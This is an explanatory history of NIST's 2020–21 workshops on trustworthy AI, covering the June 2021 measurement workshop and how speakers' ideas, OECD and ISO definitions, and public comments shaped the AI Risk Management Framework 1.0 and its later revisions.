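In the final session, members of the planning committee drew out four themes:

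- Measurement should cover more than a model's code or outputs, and should include the people and institutions around it.
- Independent overseers, and the people who use or operate a system, should take part in reviewing it.
- Developers should keep testing after release and respond to feedback, because new data may differ from the training data.
- Designers should put as much effort into handling failures as into improving performance.

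All but the third are at least partly about people and institutions, so the committee had moved somewhat towards Hirsch's position. But it still supported measurement. Jeannette Wing of Columbia University accepted that many attributes of trustworthiness might be hard to measure formally, but urged researchers to develop metrics for as many as possible.

### The measurement workshop of June 2021

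In autumn 2020, Tabassi told FedScoop that she hoped to build a resource centre that would be "a metrologist's guide to AI" (metrology is the science of measurement). From 15 to 17 June 2021, NIST held an online workshop to find out where the main gaps were and what it should work on. NIST's *AI Measurement and Evaluation Workshop* (2021) lists three keynotes and twelve panels. The third panel was a discussion among the speakers from the second.

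Two of the keynote speakers, Jason Matheny and Lynne Parker, had been on the webinar panel and now worked at the White House. According to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Measurement and Evaluation Workshop Summary*, Matheny listed deliberate attacks and rare, extreme events among the challenges, since developers optimise many systems for the average case. Parker said that a policy that only required tools to be explainable would be almost meaningless. The third speaker, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, had led the creation of ImageNet, a large set of labelled pictures that became a standard test for computer vision. She said that, with hindsight, she would have handled privacy and bias better and shown objects in more cluttered settings.

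Michael Hind of IBM explained why methods for testing ordinary software do not transfer easily to machine learning. In both cases, testers check whether an input produces the expected output, and they pay special attention to corner cases, the unusual inputs most likely to cause trouble. If a bank's software must reject applicants under 18, a tester knows to try someone who turns 18 tomorrow. For a system that learned its rules from data, the corner cases are often unclear or unknown. Nobody can list every odd combination of income, job and credit history that a loan model might score wrongly, or say what the right score would be for each.

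Several speakers suggested ways to search for such failures. Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic preferred many fairly reliable tests to a few very reliable ones. Sameer Singh of the University of California, Irvine, changes an input in a specific way and checks whether the output responds as expected. For example, a loan applicant's score should not fall if only their income rises. Lora Aroyo of Google described a project that recruited members of the public to find inputs on which a system was confidently wrong. None of these methods can show that a system has no failures left.

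That limitation matters most for security, because an attacker will look for the failures that testers missed. Nicolas Papernot of the University of Toronto said that security requires analyzing the worst case, not the average one. He added that most benchmarks test a model in isolation rather than the full system around it. SEI had made a similar complaint about the draft taxonomy. Pin-Yu Chen of IBM warned that making a model more accurate does not make it more resistant to attack. Bill Scherlis of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency judged that machine learning was not trustworthy and was unlikely to become trustworthy enough for autonomous military missions. Sanjeev Mohindra of MIT Lincoln Laboratory was more hopeful about whole systems, since an input that fools the model may not fool the person working with it.

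A member of the panel on future work, which was made up entirely of NIST staff, conceded that developers were producing new models faster than anyone could produce adequate tests for them. Ludwig Schmidt of the University of Washington pointed out that researchers also reuse the same ImageNet test pictures many times, so a model may improve on those pictures without improving on others. Both problems support Copan's caution about certification, because a certificate could rest on an outdated test.

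Another speaker on the NIST panel distinguished trusted systems from trustworthy ones. People can trust a bad system and distrust a good one. Surveys can measure how much users trust a loan model, but they provide little evidence of how well it predicts defaults. Speakers on a later panel, about systems that work with people, agreed that the aim should be to calibrate trust, not simply to increase it. A loan officer whose trust is well calibrated would rely on the model for the kinds of applicant it predicts well and check its scores for the rest. The distinction between trust and trustworthiness partly reconciles Copan with Hirsch, because tests can show how much trust a system deserves, but only a study of its users can show how much they actually trust it.

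A panel on the last day discussed complex, contextual and abstract concepts. The agenda gave explainability, bias, trustworthiness and safety as examples, but the talks were mostly about other topics, so their lessons apply to NIST's characteristics only by analogy. David Ferrucci of the company Elemental Cognition argued that current benchmarks measured machines' understanding of language poorly, because machines that scored well still made basic errors. Ben Carterette of Spotify wanted to measure listeners' delight, but few listeners click "thumbs up", and letting a song play to the end is only indirect evidence that someone enjoyed it. He recommended estimating the uncertainty in such indirect measures instead of trying to make them more precise.

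People may also disagree about the right answer. Ellen Voorhees, the NIST researcher who moderated the panel, said that specialists in document search handle this by choosing one person's judgement as the standard. That is reasonable for judging whether a document is relevant to a search, but it would work badly for judging whether a loan decision is fair, because the result could depend on whether NIST asked the bank or the applicant.

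## How the series fed into the AI Risk Management Framework

When the series opened in August 2020, NIST had no orders to write a risk management framework for AI. Congress gave the order in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021, after the bias workshop and a few weeks before the explainability workshop. NIST published version 1.0 of the framework two years later. Its seven characteristics of trustworthy AI overlap heavily with Copan's, and it cites two reports that grew out of the workshops. But it never mentions the series, and NIST had many other sources.

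### From the Act to version 1.0

Congress gave NIST two years to work with public and private organisations to develop a voluntary framework for trustworthy AI. The framework had to include common definitions for aspects of trustworthiness such as explainability, transparency, safety, privacy, security, robustness, fairness and bias. NIST's lists already covered most of these, though not transparency.

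The formal work began the month after the measurement workshop of June 2021:

- July 2021: request for information, a formal call for written views from the public
- October 2021: first framework workshop
- December 2021: concept paper
- 17 March 2022: initial draft, with a second workshop on 29–31 March
- 18 August 2022: second draft, with a third workshop on 18–19 October
- 26 January 2023: version 1.0

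The public had until 29 April 2022 to comment on the initial draft. The deadline for comments on the second draft was 29 September, according to Mitchell (2022) in *NIST releases latest draft of risk management framework for artificial intelligence*.

### How the list of characteristics changed

The table shows how the list changed from the webinar to version 1.0. Tabassi gave her second list in March 2021, when she welcomed participants to the National Academies workshop. The letters in the 2022 column stand for the three classes in NIST's initial draft: technical characteristics (T), socio-technical characteristics (S) and guiding principles (G).

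| Copan, August 2020 | Tabassi, autumn 2020 | Tabassi, March 2021 | Initial draft, March 2022 | Version 1.0, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, reliability | Accuracy, reliability, robustness | Robustness, generalizability | Accuracy (T), reliability (T), robustness (T) | Valid and reliable |
| Safety | – | Safety | Safety (S) | Safe |
| Resilience | Security | Security | Resilience or ML security (T) | Secure and resilient |
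| Explainability | Explainability | Interpretability | Explainability (S), interpretability (S) | Explainable and interpretable |
| Privacy | – | Privacy | Privacy (S) | Privacy-enhanced |
| Avoiding bias | Objectivity | Fairness | Managing bias (S), fairness (G) | Fair, with harmful bias managed |
| – | – | – | Accountability (G), transparency (G) | Accountable and transparent |

NIST's initial draft of the *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022) classed a characteristic as technical if developers controlled it directly and could measure it by standard criteria. Socio-technical characteristics depended on how people use and perceive a system, and nobody could yet measure them automatically. Guiding principles were broader social norms. For instance, a bank's developers could calculate a loan model's error rate themselves, but they would have to ask loan officers whether its explanations made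 sense.

The division was questionable from the start. NIST put accuracy in the technical class, but wrote in the same draft that the acceptable level of accuracy depends heavily on context. Developers can count a loan model's mistakes, but they can't decide on technical grounds how many wrongly refused applicants are too many.

NIST dropped the three classes in the second draft, released in August 2022. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NIST Releases Second Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), a law firm's summary, describes seven interrelated elements, none ranked above the others. NIST warned in the draft that dealing with each element separately would not make a system trustworthy. The final text, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), calls every characteristic socio-technical. A purely technical class would contradict this, which is probably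 why NIST dropped the classes, although the final text does not discuss the change. Version 1.0 does have a slight hierarchy, in which "valid and reliable" is a necessary condition of trustworthiness and "accountable and transparent" relates to all the other characteristics.

Accuracy, first on Copan's list, no longer has its own entry in version 1.0 of the framework. The initial draft defined it as how correctly a model captures a relationship in its training data. By that definition, the skin-lesion model that relied on surgical scars could pass as accurate, because the scars were in the training pictures. Version 1.0 treats accuracy as contributing to validity, which requires objective evidence that a system meets the requirements of a specific intended use. This is close to fitness for purpose, the other half of Copan's definition. NIST also wants accuracy tests to use data that represents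 the expected conditions of use. Generalizability, which Tabassi listed separately in 2021, became another name for robustness.

The initial draft treated resilience and security as one property, while the final text distinguishes them. If an intruder poisons the training data for a bank's loan model and the bank quickly restores the model, the system is resilient. Security includes resilience but also covers keeping the intruder out.

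NIST also distinguishes between transparency, explainability, and interpretability. Transparency can show what happened in a system, explainability how it reached a decision, and interpretability why it did so and what the result means to the user. For example, an applicant might learn that a model scored the application (transparency), how the model weighs debt against income (explainability), and why the score led to a refusal (interpretability).

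The move from objectivity to fairness was a bigger step for a measurement agency. According to FedScoop, Tabassi told an audience in autumn 2020 that NIST's report on terminology would not use the word "ethical" because the concept is inherently cultural. Version 1.0 includes fairness, though it acknowledges that perceptions of fairness also differ among cultures. NIST adds that a system can be unfair even after its developers have reduced harmful bias. Copan's definition would not have covered this kind of unfairness. For example, a loan model might make equally few errors in every ethnic group but be available only through an app that blind people cannot use.

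"Accountable and transparent" is the only entry with no counterpart on Copan's list or either of Tabassi's. NIST reasons that trustworthy AI depends on accountability, which in turn requires transparency. It is hard to determine whether an opaque system is accurate, secure or fair. People also often need information about a system before they can seek redress, since an applicant, for example, cannot challenge a model's score without knowing that a model was involved.

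Every item on Copan's list survived at least in part, but NIST dropped a sentence from the initial draft which said that even when a system satisfies measures of fairness, "sometimes the harm of a system is in its existence." The 20 civil rights and community groups had made much the same argument about bias in 2021. In the final text, NIST instead advises organisations to stop developing and deploying a system whose risks are unacceptable until they can manage those risks sufficiently. This instruction is clearer, but it implies that every system could become acceptable, which the groups denied.

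### Evidence that the workshops had an influence

According to NIST, version 1.0 drew on the request for information, three workshops (October 2021, March 2022 and October 2022), comments on the concept paper and both drafts, and various public forums and small meetings. This list covers only the period of the framework's development, which started after the earlier series had ended, so the "public forums" do not include that series.

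The framework cites two reports from the series. For more on bias, it refers readers to SP 1270, the final report on the subject, and it adopts that report's three categories. NIST announced SP 1270 and the framework's initial draft in a single notice in March 2022. For interpretability, the framework refers readers to "Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence". These citations show that the reports fed into the framework, but the workshops' contribution is less clear because nobody recorded which ideas in the reports came from participants.

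The 2019 plan for AI standards links the series to the framework more indirectly. NIST names the plan as one of the framework's three origins, along with the Act and the recommendations of the National Security Commission on AI. NIST had counted the workshops as work on that plan, so the series and the framework belong to the same programme. The series therefore probably influenced the framework, but this link does not show what that influence was.

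Many ideas from the series recur in version 1.0. Copan called for a common language and taxonomy, and Tabassi told the National Academies workshop that NIST wanted a vocabulary that people from different disciplines could share. One of the framework's ten stated aims is to provide common language. Tabassi also described a trade-off between explainability and accuracy, and left the choice to users. Version 1.0 describes a similar trade-off and lets organisations decide how much risk to accept, but adds that they should resolve such trade-offs transparently and justifiably.

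All four themes that the National Academies planning committee drew from its workshop have counterparts in the framework too. NIST advises organisations to measure a system's social impact and the way people work with it, as well as the model. It also advises them to bring in assessors who did not build the system, monitor the system in use, and make sure it can fail safely. NIST calls trustworthiness "a social concept", which is close to Tad Hirsch's view that trust arises in use. Like Hirsch, it wants people affected by a system to be able to appeal its results.

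Resemblances like these are fairly weak evidence that the workshops influenced the framework. Trade-offs, monitoring and independent review are standard concerns in risk management, and Congress had already asked for common definitions. The phrase "knowledge limits", the name of the fourth principle in the explainability report, is more distinctive. Under the framework, organisations should document an AI system's knowledge limits and show that it fails safely beyond them. A bank, for example, would record that its model cannot score restaurant chains and check what happens when someone submits one. But the phrase was already in the August 2020 draft, before the explainability workshop, so NIST's own researchers are a more likely source than the participants.

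NIST did not adopt every suggestion. At the March 2021 workshop Jenn Wortman Vaughan of Microsoft Research described a fairness checklist for AI developers, and Hirsch suggested that NIST promote checklists and outside verification for privacy instead of metrics. NIST said in both the initial draft and version 1.0 that its framework was not a checklist. In the draft it also said that nobody should use the framework to certify an AI system, in line with Copan's warning about premature certification, but it left that sentence out of version 1.0.

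The third kind of evidence is the overlap in people between the workshops and the framework. Tabassi opened the bias workshop, led the programme that produced the framework, and spoke at the second and third framework workshops. NIST cites version 1.0 as Tabassi (2023). Andrew Burt, a panellist at the bias workshop, and Patrick Hall, a panellist at the explainability workshop, later co-wrote SP 1270. They are the clearest examples of outside speakers whose work reached the framework.

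Hall also moderated the panel on governance at the second framework workshop. Two of its three panellists, Agus Sudjianto of Wells Fargo and Teresa Tung of Accenture, had also spoken in the series. According to the agenda NIST published, Jack Clark of Anthropic, Kush Varshney of IBM and Wortman Vaughan returned on other panels. At least six of the 48 outside speakers and moderators had taken part in the series. Courtney Lang of ITI, who had been on a panel at the explainability workshop, spoke at the third framework workshop.

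This continuity is real, but most of the speakers were new, and those who returned could have changed their minds or learned from other work in the meantime. The series more plausibly influenced the framework through Tabassi and her colleagues at NIST, who heard the discussions and then drafted it.

### The OECD, ISO and the public comments

Version 1.0 draws more visibly on the work of international bodies than on the workshops. NIST adapted its definition of an AI system from the OECD's 2019 recommendation and took its term for the people involved, "AI actors", from another OECD publication. NIST had found no standard AI life cycle in 2020, but it chose the OECD's for the second draft, FedScoop (2022) reported.

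The OECD may also help explain the one new entry, transparency. Its principles include transparency and accountability, and in the initial draft NIST matched its own terms to those of the OECD, the European Union's proposed AI Act and a US executive order on government use of AI. Karine Perset of the OECD spoke at the second workshop, and much of the reading suggested by that workshop's panellists on international approaches came from the OECD and the EU (listed in NIST 2022). Nozha Boujemaa, who had worked on both the EU's ethical guidelines for AI and the OECD's principles, spoke at the third. But Congress had named transparency in the Act, so NIST would probably have added it even without the workshops.

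Most of the framework's technical definitions come from a vocabulary of trustworthiness that ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published in 2022. NIST quotes its definitions of accuracy, reliability, robustness and safety, and adapts its definition of resilience. So the framework has the common language that Copan wanted, but NIST took much of it from an international committee instead of working it out with the workshop participants.

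Public comments can also be matched to particular changes. In notes on NIST's initial draft, Chris McClean of the consultancy Avanade asked for a clear distinction between security, the ability to prevent attacks, and resilience, the ability to keep operating through them. McClean also disputed NIST's statement that trustworthiness and risk are inversely related, arguing that a driverless car carries more inherent risk than most systems and therefore needs to be more trustworthy. Other notes said that privacy is something people expect a system to respect, not a characteristic of the system, and that managing bias is an activity, while the corresponding characteristic is fairness.

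Version 1.0 separates security from resilience, leaves out the inverse relationship, and replaces "privacy" and "managing bias" with "privacy-enhanced" and "fair". Other commenters may have made the same points, so Avanade's influence is uncertain. Still, these changes followed specific requests, and nothing comparable links a remark at one of the 2020–21 workshops to a line in the framework.

NIST did not accept every suggestion. McClean asked for a definition of bias, giving the example of a loan model that rejects people from one postcode more often than equally creditworthy people elsewhere. Version 1.0 of the framework, published more than two years after NIST's workshop on bias, includes the three categories of bias but no single definition.

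### What organisations do with the characteristics

Version 1.0 organises risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Under govern, a bank would write the characteristics into its policies, decide who is responsible for AI risks, and train its staff. This function applies to the whole organisation and supports the other three.

The map function establishes context. Before building a loan model, the bank would set out the model's purpose, the people it could affect, the relevant laws and what might go wrong. It should then know enough to make a first decision on whether to go ahead. The manage function comes after measurement. The bank ranks the risks and chooses to reduce, transfer, avoid or accept each one. It also plans for incidents, appeals and switching the model off.

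The characteristics matter most in the measure function, which has a separate item for nearly every one. An organisation must demonstrate that a system is valid, reliable and safe before deploying it, but for privacy, security and fairness it need only examine or evaluate the system and document the results. A bank could therefore complete the fairness item by recording that its model wrongly refuses good borrowers in one group three times as often as in another. The manage function would require it to respond only if it considered the problem a high priority.

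Version 1.0 also falls short of Copan's plan to supply tests for every building block. NIST concedes that there is no consensus on robust ways to measure trustworthiness, sets no thresholds, and tells organisations to document any characteristic they cannot or will not measure. This is more honest than supplying weak tests and fits what speakers said at the measurement workshop, but a bank that adopts the framework still has to choose its own tests and pass marks.

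### The framework in late 2026

Version 1.0 remains the current edition. NIST has built on it with a profile for generative AI (July 2024) and a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure (April 2026). The seven characteristics were still in use when Vassilev (2025), in *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy*, told a software security forum that no organisation can maximise all of them at once. One example was a conflict between explainability and resistance to attack.

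NIST had promised a formal review of the framework by 2028. Before then, in its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, according to a notice on the web version of NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023). As of August 2026, the notice listed a revised version as in progress, and NIST does not appear to have released one by early December.

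The instruction only loosely matches version 1.0 of the framework, which does not contain the words "misinformation" or "climate change" but does have an item on environmental impact. The obvious target is a category under the Govern function that prioritizes diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in the workforce. It is unclear whether NIST will also change the entry on fairness, which mentions equity but is not named in the instruction.

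NIST has begun to replace the term "artificial intelligence". Its page listing AI workshops, which dates from June 2020, is now titled *ITL Super Intelligence Engagement*. NIST gives no reason for the new name, and the page still describes the workshops' aim as a shared understanding of "trustworthy AI". On 9 November 2026, NIST released a new draft of its taxonomy of attacks that refers to "SI systems" (NIST, 2026). The draft focuses on systems that act as agents, but its subject is still adversarial machine learning, so NIST seems to have changed its terminology rather than its field of work.
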